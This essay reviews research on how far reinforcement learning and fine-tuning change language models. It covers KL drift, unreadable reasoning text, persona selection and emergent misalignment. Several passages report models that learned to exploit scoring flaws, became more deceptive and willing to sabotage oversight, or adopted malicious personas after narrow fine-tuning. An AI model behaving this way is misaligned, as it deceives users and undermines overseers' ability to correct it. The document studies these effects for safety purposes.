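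An explicit KL penalty usually measures distance from a fixed reference model, so it pulls the model back harder the further it moves. Without one, the main restraint is that the model runs out of prompts to learn from, because GRPO gets no signal from a prompt once all its sampled answers are correct.

That restraint is weaker when the tasks are hard. The least KL divergence needed to master a prompt is minus the logarithm of the starting success rate, so the prompts that a model rarely gets right need the largest changes, and runs with few attempts per prompt often skip them. Pu and colleagues calculate the chance that a group of $n$ attempts includes both a success and a failure, which GRPO needs in order to learn from a prompt. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance is

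$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

A model that solves a prompt 5% of the time has a 34% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts and an 81% chance in 32. Developers who can run more attempts will therefore train on more of the prompts that require a large change.

### Movement after the tasks are solved

Pu and colleagues found that a model can keep changing after it runs out of things to learn. They trained Qwen3-14B on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday applications that an agent operates by writing Python code. At every step, the agent made 32 attempts at each of the same 90 tasks, and an attempt earned a reward only if it passed every test for the task. Within about ten steps, the agent solved every task in at least one of its 32 attempts. Later in training, the average reward was above 0.99.

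One run had a light penalty on KL divergence from the starting model, and another had none. The two were nearly identical for the first half of training. After about step 70, the entropy of the run without the penalty collapsed.

| Run, at step 90 | Entropy | Score on development tasks |
|---|---|---|
| With KL penalty | 0.217 | 87.3% |
| Without KL penalty | 0.038 | 81.6% |

On the main set of test tasks, removing the penalty lowered performance by 7.0 points. Pu and colleagues explain that repeated training on the same tasks reinforces whatever patterns have already earned a reward. GRPO's scaling may add to this effect. If 31 of 32 attempts succeed, the one failure gets an advantage of about −5.6 and each success about +0.18, so a single failure still produces a strong update when there is almost nothing left to learn.

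They call this policy drift, meaning that the model samples answers from a different distribution than the update assumes. They don't report distance from the starting model, which is a different quantity. A model that settles on one of its usual approaches can lose most of its entropy and still be fairly close to its starting point in reverse KL, like the model in the earlier example that stopped writing JavaScript. Forward KL would show the loss more clearly.

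The most harmful change they tested was to split each batch of attempts between two updates, so that the second update learned from attempts the model had made before the first. This lowered the score by 17.4 points. It also doubled the number of updates, so stale attempts may not be the whole cause of the drop. They ran each variant only once.

The collapse resembles the late instability Lai and colleagues saw in their GRPO runs without a KL penalty, and is further evidence that a penalty matters more as training goes on.

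Du and colleagues describe another change that had little to do with getting more answers right. In a heavily trained run on mathematics problems, the average length of an answer to a training prompt fell from 205 tokens to 9. The model had learned to give the final answer without any working, and its reward stayed high. It still wrote solutions of normal length on problems outside the training data. A standard forgetting benchmark would probably have missed the change, because it appeared only on prompts like those the model had trained on.

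### Drift in the reasoning text

Reasoning models write out their working before the final answer, and in RLVR the reward often depends only on that answer. Sullivan and Koller ask what happens to the working when nothing rewards it for being readable. They define a model's language drift as

$$\text{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{KL}\big(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|x)\big)\big]$$

where $P_{\text{human}}$ is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write for prompt $x$. They then prove three results:

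1. Training on a reward for correct answers allows unlimited drift.
2. SFT has a finite upper limit on drift.
3. Any limit on drift also limits the reward that a model can reach.

The first result holds because any reasoning text that leads to the right answer earns the same reward, so a model can move to stranger and stranger text without losing reward. SFT penalises a model for giving low probability to any text in its training distribution. If the loss never rises, no text in that distribution can fall to probability zero, which keeps the drift finite. But the limit depends on the rarest texts in the distribution and could be enormous, so it offers little practical protection. Sullivan and Koller also say that RLVR permits drift without necessarily causing it, and that an SFT run could drift more than an RLVR run on the same task.

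The third result allows a very capable model to remain readable, because the definition of drift includes the final answers. Suppose that people get a question right 90% of the time. A model that writes exactly the same reasoning as they do but is wrong only once in a million has a drift of about 1.06 nats. As its errors disappear, its drift grows without limit, while its reasoning stays just as readable. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the answers alone can produce the drift. They argue that a correct answer after unchanged, incorrect reasoning would mean that the words had changed their meaning, but this argument applies only to questions that people usually get wrong.

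Their experiments test readability more directly. They trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with SFT on written solutions and with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They repeated each run with five random seeds. They then cut each piece of reasoning off at ten points and gave the partial text, without the question, to three small instruction-tuned models. These models had to guess the trained model's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

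The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and the difference in readability between the two methods. The readability comparison uses checkpoints with similar accuracy. A negative number means the reasoning was harder to follow after RLVR.

| Base model | Accuracy before training | After RLVR | After SFT | Readability, RLVR minus SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.18 |
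| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.01 |

Before training, all three models tended to answer the question and then invent new ones until they ran out of space. Qwen could already solve most of the problems, so about two-thirds of its measured improvement came from learning to stop. The other two models had to learn to solve them. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift is a side effect of learning new behaviour. When a model can already do the task, training finds a solution close to the original model, as Shenfeld and colleagues describe, and the model's language hardly changes.

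This hypothesis is reasonable, but it rests on three models, only one of which could already do the task. The comparison is also between RLVR and SFT, and leaves out the base models' reasoning before training. SFT taught the models to copy tidy human solutions, so it may have made their reasoning easier to read while RLVR left it about as muddled as before. Sullivan and Koller treat readability only as a proxy for drift, and plan to add more datasets.

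A second test is relevant to whether reinforcement learning finds the KL-minimal solution. Sullivan and Koller replaced the readers with models trained from the same starting model by the same method, but with a different random seed. For Llama and Gemma, the RLVR models were worse at following each other's reasoning than the SFT models. If training always converged on the single solution closest to the starting model, models trained with different seeds should write in much the same way. The runs may have stopped too early to converge, since they solved at most a quarter of the problems, but the result gives no sign that they were approaching the same solution.

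None of these experiments varied the length of training, and the evidence from larger runs is mostly anecdotal. DeepSeek reported that the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, one of the models in the sparsity counts, was hard to read and mixed languages, and that a penalty for mixing languages improved readability but lowered performance. Sullivan and Koller caution that bilingual people mix languages too, so language mixing may not count as drift. They also cite a 2025 study by Jose, who found illegible passages in the reasoning of frontier models. Performance fell considerably when he removed them, so the passages were apparently useful.

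### Drift in internal features

Du and colleagues studied how a model's internal activity changed during training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to something recognisable, such as a line break or an arithmetic symbol. A separate autoencoder for each checkpoint would give different features, so they trained a single one on activity from the starting model and all the later checkpoints.

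They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics problems and saved a checkpoint every 50 steps. They call this starting model the base model, although it had already been tuned as an assistant. At layer 27 of 28, 32 of the 12,288 features were active at a time. Over 600 steps, the overlap between the trained model's active features and the starting model's fell steadily from 1.0 to 0.716. If the two sets are equally large, about 83% of the features in one are also in the other.

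The change was mostly in the last layers and mainly involved formatting. Features for arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and new steps became more active, while features for the people, objects and units in a problem became less active. Du and colleagues describe the drift as small and gradual, and find that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities the model already had.

The drift may also have been small because the model learned very little mathematics. The reward required a correct answer in a set format, and by that standard accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5%. When Du and colleagues ignored the format, it rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. They produced much the same improvement without any training by adding the directions of the strengthened features to the starting model's internal activity. We can't learn much about how far the model would move in learning something difficult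 from a run that mainly teaches it how to present its answers.

The timing of the changes also makes it harder to generalise from short runs. About 86% of the feature strengthening happened in the first 50 steps, while reasoning improved later and more slowly. After 2,000 further steps at a constant learning rate, accuracy ignoring answer format reached 40.8%. Du and colleagues compare this with 30.0%, which seems to be the original starting model's score, since only 10.8% of the answers behind that figure used the required format. Their confidence intervals elsewhere imply a test of about 120 problems, so the gain is about 13. The overlap of 0.716 covers only the first 600 steps.

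They also checked whether training had taught a model to solve problems it could never solve before. They used 29 GSM8K problems that the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token, but got right after reinforcement learning. With 64 random attempts per problem, the base model solved all 29 at least once, and its average success rate on a single attempt was 23.5%. Raising the success rate on a problem from 23.5% to 100% takes a change of only about 1.4 nats.

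Pu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about AppWorld, arguing that reinforcement learning added abilities that repeated sampling can't reach. Their trained agent solved 86.9% of the main test tasks in one attempt each, whereas the starting model solved 58.9% given four attempts per task. But four attempts are too few to show this. In the GSM8K test, four attempts would have solved only about 60% of the problems that the base model could solve in 64. The agent's improvement is very large, but we don't know how much of it was already within the starting model's reach.

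### What outsiders cannot measure

The developers of the strongest closed models release no checkpoints from before or after reinforcement learning, so outside researchers can't count the changed weights, compare the singular values or estimate the KL divergence from the starting model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is an exception because both its checkpoints are public, but their 8-bit format hides much of the change.

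Developers also rarely publish the details that would allow an estimate, such as the learning rate, the number of updates, the strength of any KL penalty and how often they repeated the same tasks. These could matter as much as total compute. A long run with a strong KL penalty and a steady supply of new tasks might stay closer to its starting model than a short run that repeats the same 90 tasks.

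Behaviour is easier to observe from outside, but it is hard to trace to a cause. An odd passage in a closed model's reasoning could come from long reinforcement learning, from the SFT data before it, or from an undisclosed reward. Without the starting model, researchers can't tell whether the oddity predates reinforcement learning.

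## Does a small change mean a shallow one?

In short runs on open models, researchers can measure how far reinforcement learning moves the weights, the outputs and the scores on old tests, and the movement is often small. But the thin-layer picture is about character. The argument from the measurements to that picture goes roughly like this:

1. Reinforcement learning changes few stored weights, costs the model few of its earlier abilities, and keeps its answers close to those of the starting model.
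2. The trained model is therefore almost the same as the starting model.
3. The starting model is almost the same as the base model.
4. The base model's dispositions therefore survive in the assistant.

Because rounding accounts for much of the sparsity, the argument that the change is shallow depends mainly on low forgetting and small KL divergence. Most of the experiments found both. But neither shows that the starting model is close to the base model. A model can also give mostly the same answers as before while behaving very differently in the few cases that matter.

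### Two expectations about post-training

The persona selection model is close to the thin-layer picture, and Marks and colleagues give the fullest account of it. On this view, predicting the next line of a novel or a forum argument takes some model of the people in it, so a base model learns to simulate many characters. Post-training then selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to earlier writers, including janus, the pseudonymous author who described language models as simulators in 2022. *llms roleplay characters*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a more informal version, arguing that most developers decided how the Assistant should behave (cheerful, helpful, never embarrassing to the company) and left the base model to "work out what kind of person acts like that."

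Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. First, post-training may teach "not much new." A base model was trained on a lot of good and bad code, and it often writes bad code because that is a likely continuation. Training it to write good code mostly changes which kind it produces. Second, adjusting an existing character is an easy way to fit the training data. Nearly all post-training consists of conversations in which a helpful, knowledgeable person could plausibly have given the desired answer, so the model has little need to develop a different way of pursuing goals.

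The opposing view is that training on outcomes will build goals or habits that no character in the pretraining text had. The clearest precedent is game-playing networks that started from random weights and learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning, without human games to copy. They had no characters to draw on, so any goal-directed behaviour they showed must have come from the training.

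Marks and colleagues take this possibility seriously. They expect that "massively scaling up post-training" will create opportunities for a model to develop goals that belong to no character, and that heavily trained models will resemble their base models less. They think this is most likely if developers train models on tasks very unlike anything in human writing, such as reading industrial sensors or running equipment across hundreds of factories. Post-training grew a great deal in 2025, but they did not notice their account predicting behaviour any worse by the end of the year. They present this as an impression, not a measurement.

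The two sides also disagree about how much post-training can teach. Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Guo and colleagues, in which language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining data. They also cite a study by Donoway and colleagues, in which small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire the skill from scratch. If both are right, how much post-training can teach depends on the task and the amount of training, and it can sometimes do more than elicit abilities the model already had.

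### How many tokens does training change?

The best evidence for the thin-layer picture comes from comparing a base model with its trained version token by token. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) did this for Llama 2 and its chat version. They had the chat model answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most likely token, and checked where each token ranked in the base model's predictions given the same question and answer so far.

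On average, 77.7% of the chat model's tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were in its top three. The tokens that shifted most were mostly stylistic, such as "Hello", "However" and "Remember". Words that conveyed an answer's facts were usually the base model's first choice too. The differences were largest at the start of an answer and shrank as it went on. Lin and colleagues also got assistant-like answers from base models without further training, by placing a system prompt and three well-written example conversations before the question. On their own test, some base models prompted this way matched or beat the tuned versions.

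The comparison makes the two models look more alike than they would be in use, because the base model always continues an answer that the chat model has already begun. An opening such as "Thank you for asking!" strongly cues it to continue like an assistant. The result is still good evidence for the idea behind persona selection, because the base model can play the assistant once something prompts it to.

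Lin and colleagues studied chat models from before reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards became common. Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team did a similar study of that kind of training in *Sparse but Critical* (2026), comparing the Qwen2.5-32B base model with two versions trained for mathematics, one with DAPO and the other, called SimpleRL, with GRPO under tighter constraints. The team measured the difference at each token with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that ranges from 0 to about 0.69.

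On competition mathematics problems, divergence from the base model was near zero at more than 83% of token positions after DAPO and more than 98% after SimpleRL. SFT on the same base model shifted far more positions, throughout the answer. At the positions that reinforcement learning changed substantially, the trained model's most likely token was already among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time with DAPO and more than 90% with SimpleRL.

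The team then tested whether these few positions mattered. They let one model write the answer but took the next token from the other wherever the two differed strongly. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-32B on the AIME 2024 mathematics test.

| Model writing the answer | Tokens taken from | Average number swapped | Share of tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
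| Base | SimpleRL | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 | 5% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Swapping in about 30 tokens from the base model erased all of SimpleRL's gains. These tokens usually looked reasonable, and a human reader would often have considered them interchangeable with SimpleRL's own. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps rose, so the improvement did not depend on a single token.

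Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, draw the strongest conclusion from evidence of this kind. They compared four pairs of Qwen models, each consisting of a base model and a version trained with GRPO or PPO. The paired models preferred different tokens at only 1.0% to 4.1% of positions, mostly ones where the base model was already uncertain. At the positions where they differed, the trained model's choice was, on average, close to second in the base model's ranking. The researchers write that the trained model never preferred a token outside the base model's top five, but in their table it did so at 0.01% to 0.12% of positions.

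The paper also reports that replacing the base model's token with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly. It treats this match as proof that the replaced tokens cause the improvement, but the match was guaranteed. Both models always chose their most likely token, so replacing the base model's choice at every disagreement produces the trained model's answer word for word. This would be true of any two models, however different. The informative result is that few replacements were needed.

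Another experiment by Akgül and colleagues is more persuasive because its result was not guaranteed. They trained a LoRA adapter, with fewer than 0.5% as many parameters as the base model, to imitate the RL-trained model's token probabilities on 100 problems. With the adapter, the base model matched the RL-trained model's accuracy on two mathematics tests. They conclude that reinforcement learning for reasoning selects among things the base model could already do. That seems mostly right for these models and for mathematics.

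How close reinforcement learning keeps a model to its base depends partly on what the training signal rewards. *Rebellious Student* (2026) examines RLRT, a variant that encourages exploration, on 30 problems that the base model rarely solved. At positions where the model had changed a lot, RLRT moved tokens with a base-model probability below 0.001 to first place more than ten times as often as the other methods in the comparison did. Only about half of its top 20 tokens at these positions were in the base model's top 20.

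### What a small average can hide

Suppose that training leaves 98% of token positions exactly as they were. The remaining 2% can still amount to a large change, because the KL divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at its tokens. For a trained model $\pi$ and a starting model $\pi_0$,

$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t} D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

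where $y_{<t}$ is the prompt and the part of the answer written before token $t$. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, 20 changed positions with a divergence of 0.5 nats each add up to 10 nats. The average per token is 0.01 nats, which sounds negligible. But a divergence of 10 nats means that a typical answer from the trained model is about 22,000 times less likely to come from the starting model.

The changed positions can also be the ones that decide what kind of answer the model gives. When a model stops refusing a dangerous request, as in the earlier example, the change may lie almost entirely in the first word or two. Marks and colleagues note that once an answer begins compliantly, the model will usually continue it that way. Over an answer of 450 tokens, the 4.5 nats in that example average 0.01 nats per token, the same as in the case where the model took up a slightly different style of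 reasoning.

Lin and colleagues' list of changed words includes "cannot", "sorry" and other tokens that begin refusals or warnings. Refusals are dispositions, though from the outside they look like a small matter of style. Describing alignment as mostly stylistic is therefore accurate as a count of tokens, but it puts the model's willingness to help with something dangerous in the same category as its habit of greeting users.

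Averaging over prompts hides changes in the same way. The law that Shenfeld and colleagues propose links divergence on the new task to losses on standard benchmarks, so it can't be used to detect a change in a rare situation that neither the training prompts nor the benchmarks include. The situations that matter most for a model's character, such as an opportunity to deceive the person supervising it, are rare in both.

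The evidence from single tokens gives the thin-layer picture some support as a claim about abilities. If the trained model's tokens are nearly always among the base model's own top few, the base model could already produce the trained behaviour. The evidence doesn't help much with dispositions, because a base model can produce almost every kind of behaviour, including both the refusal and the dangerous answer.

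### Most runs began with an assistant

The claim that the starting model is almost the same as the base model has the least support. Most of the forgetting studies, and eight of the ten models that Mukherjee and colleagues counted, started from a model already trained with SFT, so the comparison begins after SFT had turned the text predictor into an assistant. Low forgetting in such a run shows that reinforcement learning leaves an assistant mostly as it was, so one that was evasive or inclined to flatter before the run probably still is afterward.

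The earlier stage, SFT, also doesn't look thin by the same measures. It changed about 93% of the stored weights in Tülu 3 8B, and in the Qwen Pilot Team's comparison, it shifted far more token positions than reinforcement learning did. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compares two models trained from Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics. Reinforcement learning mainly changed logic words such as "But" and "So", while SFT also changed many words unrelated to the task. If the measurements show a thin layer at all, it is the changes from reinforcement learning, which sit on top of much larger changes from SFT.

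The token studies by Akgül and colleagues and the Qwen Pilot Team are good evidence for the thin-layer picture, because they started from base models and still found few changes. But they cover training for mathematics, which may leave a model's character alone because nothing in the task calls for a different one. Rewarding a model for agreeing with users or for finishing a job by any means might change its character.

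The other answer comes from research comparing the internals of finished assistants with those of their base models. Marks and colleagues review several such results. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model mostly still work on its post-trained version. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how much the model is behaving as an AI assistant. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Another study looked for features found only in the post-trained model, and fewer than 1% were new.

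These comparisons cover all of post-training, including SFT, so they are better evidence for the thin-layer picture than anything in the reinforcement learning papers. But the few new features often involve refusal, responses to false information, or questions about the model's own emotions, so the change appears to be concentrated in the assistant's dispositions. Marks and colleagues also warn that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to recognise than features a model learns later, in which case researchers would overestimate how much carried over.

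Recent base models may also have learned some assistant behavior in pretraining. The web now includes transcripts of earlier chatbots and text written by other models, and Marks and colleagues think this material already influences how new assistants behave. A layer over such a base model could be thin because the model had already learned much of the assistant's behavior.

The thin-layer picture also predicts that a little further training, even on something unrelated, should bring back the base model's tendencies. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) give evidence on this in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. They defined an "alignment axis" as the average difference in internal activity between the instruction-tuned and base versions of Qwen2.5-32B. They then fine-tuned the instruction-tuned model on code, some secure and some with security flaws. In all four combinations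 of data and fine-tuning method, the model moved strongly back towards the base model along this axis, with a cosine of about −0.75 to −0.80 (−1 would be movement straight back).

This fits the prediction, although the team trained without the usual chat markers, and that alone might push a model away from its chat behaviour. Models that had moved far back towards the base model still gave almost no harmful answers to ordinary questions, which is evidence against the idea that chat training hides a hostile model.

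### Abilities and dispositions

Four of the six benchmarks that Shenfeld and colleagues used measure what a model does when it is given a question and a reason to answer correctly. The other two, TruthfulQA and IFEval, come closer to testing dispositions. None of the six measures what a model does when honesty and success conflict, or when it could get a better score by cheating.

Training can change that sort of behaviour without making the model broadly malicious. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), an OpenAI paper, studied models that had learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of real coding tasks. It found no broad misalignment, but the models did become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, which none of the six benchmarks tests for.

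A deeper problem is that the same outputs can come from different dispositions. Marks and colleagues illustrate this with a base model that can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the model to answer questions knowledgeably but deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to play an Alice who lies. Or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up, in which case it isn't playing a liar, because Bob doesn't know about them. The answers on the training prompts would be the same, and so would the KL divergence from the starting model, but a model that has learned to play a liar may well lie about other things.

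The switch between Alice and Bob is an example of what Marks and colleagues call a router, a small mechanism that selects which character to play. They suggest that training a model to maximise user engagement could produce one. The router would select whichever character kept the user talking, and the whole system would then pursue engagement even if none of the characters cared about it. A router could be a very thin addition to a largely unchanged base model by any of the measures in this literature, but it would still give the system a goal that the base model did not have.

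Some new dispositions also extend beyond the layer. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening lines of a document on making a biological weapon, with no chat formatting, it always changed the subject, whereas a base model would be expected to continue the document. In the coin-flip result, the model leaned towards the outcome its Assistant prefers even while writing the user's words. Together, these results suggest that some of the Assistant's preferences have spread into the model's other writing. Marks and colleagues can explain this as one character's traits leaking into others, but they count it as evidence against the extreme view that a post-trained model is still purely a text predictor.

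### Small edits with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour could make it behave badly in general, which they called emergent misalignment. Their training data paired ordinary programming requests with code that contained undisclosed security flaws. After this training, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code.

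Drake and Eberstadt repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-32B with the same data, using LoRA at several ranks and full fine-tuning to vary how much of the model could change during training. The table shows how often the instruction-tuned model gave a coherent but misaligned answer to eight unrelated questions.

| Fine-tuning method | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4% |
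| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% |

The rank-1 adapter was the most restricted update and had the broadest effect. Full fine-tuning moved the model's internal activity about 1.75 times as far, yet the model's answers to unrelated questions stayed almost entirely normal. Drake and Eberstadt favour the explanation that a rank-1 update has too little room to learn insecure coding as a separate skill. Making the model behave like a malicious character in general also makes insecure code more likely, and it takes less capacity. With more capacity, training can teach the specific task without changing the rest of the model's behaviour.

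This finding comes from supervised fine-tuning, and the effect of rank appeared only in the 32-billion-weight model. In versions with 7 and 14 billion weights, misaligned answers stayed at about 2% or less at every rank. The rank-32 figure varied between experiments, from 3.4% to 5.1%. Full fine-tuning does not generally prevent misalignment, since the same team got about 22% misaligned answers from it when the training data was openly harmful medical advice. A rank-1 update is small only in rank, and might count as dense by the number of weights it changes.

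The location of an update matters as well as its size. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) restricted supervised fine-tuning on an unsafe persona to three consecutive layers at a time, then compared how often the persona appeared in situations like the training data and in new ones. Changes to early layers spread the persona to new situations more readily than changes to deeper layers. Two updates that change the same number of weights could therefore differ a good deal in how widely they affect behaviour.

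On-policy reinforcement learning can produce the same kind of broad change. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers in one of four areas, such as health or car maintenance. The trained models also became misaligned on unrelated questions. Their written reasoning sometimes named the character they were playing, such as a "bad boy" persona, whereas the original o3-mini had often called itself ChatGPT. Sampling from the current model may keep each step close to its existing behaviour, but it didn't prevent a broad change here.

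### Was the character already there?

In reply to these results, defenders of the thin-layer picture can make a strong case that a small edit can change behavior widely because it selects a character the base model could already play. Selecting a character takes much less change than building one. If so, emergent misalignment supports the idea that pretraining supplies the characters and post-training chooses among them.

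Marks and colleagues describe the choice as similar to updating on evidence. Let $h$ stand for a hypothesis about what kind of character the Assistant is. Training on an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ then changes the weight of each hypothesis roughly according to Bayes' rule:

$$P(h\,|\,x, y) \propto P(h\,|\,x)\,P(y\,|\,h, x)$$

Suppose that, before training, the model gives a weight of 95% to a competent and honest programmer, 4% to a careless one and 1% to a malicious one. Suppose also that these characters write code with a security flaw 1%, 30% and 60% of the time. One flawed example changes the weights to about 35%, 44% and 22%, and a second changes them to about 1%, 49% and 49%. The malicious character has gone from 1% to almost half because it often writes flawed code, although neither example mentions malice. That character would also answer questions about other subjects maliciously.

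This account explains why training on the same answers no longer makes the model broadly misaligned if the prompts openly ask for insecure code. Writing insecure code on request is weak evidence of bad character. In Drake and Eberstadt's version of this experiment, misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to zero.

Evidence from inside the models partly supports it. Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activity while it processed pretraining text, so its features describe concepts the model had before any post-training. One of them, the "toxic persona" feature, became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned ones. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traces similar features in four open models back to a pretraining collection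 of a million web documents. The documents most closely connected with them told stories about villains and domination. But besides meaning, the structure of the answers, or phrasing typical of model-written text, also played an important role in the effect, so Bayes' rule applied to characters is at best part of the mechanism.

Drake and Eberstadt tested this more directly. They took the internal direction associated with the misaligned character from one model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% when they added a random direction of the same size. The effect is small, but the two models shared no fine-tuning, so the direction must have a similar meaning in both because of their shared pretraining. They also detected the direction in the base model, before any post-training.

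For reinforcement learning, the evidence for selection is more indirect. A reward is a single number, which carries much less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues reason that if a number is enough to produce broad misalignment, training is "perhaps tapping into a representation already present in the model." They also found that the misalignment was substantially stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training, whereas safety training made no meaningful difference when they used SFT on GPT-4o. They suggest that the character of the starting model matters more in on-policy training. This makes sense because a method that learns from the model's own answers can reinforce only what the model sometimes does. Such a method would tend to stay close to its starting model and depend heavily on which characters that model was already inclined to play.

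Further training can also sometimes undo a trained behaviour, which suggests that the earlier character was still available. But the character that returns is usually the assistant, which post-training itself produced.

The reply therefore supports one part of the thin-layer picture but weakens another. It supports the claim that the base model's repertoire, including its undesirable characters, survives post-training. But a repertoire is a set of abilities, and a character that a model could play but doesn't is not a disposition. Drake and Eberstadt found that the base model could contain the misaligned direction without acting on it coherently. Selecting a character turns an ability into a disposition. In these experiments, a small edit left the base model's abilities almost untouched but changed how the system tended to act, which the thin-layer picture says should mostly stay the same.
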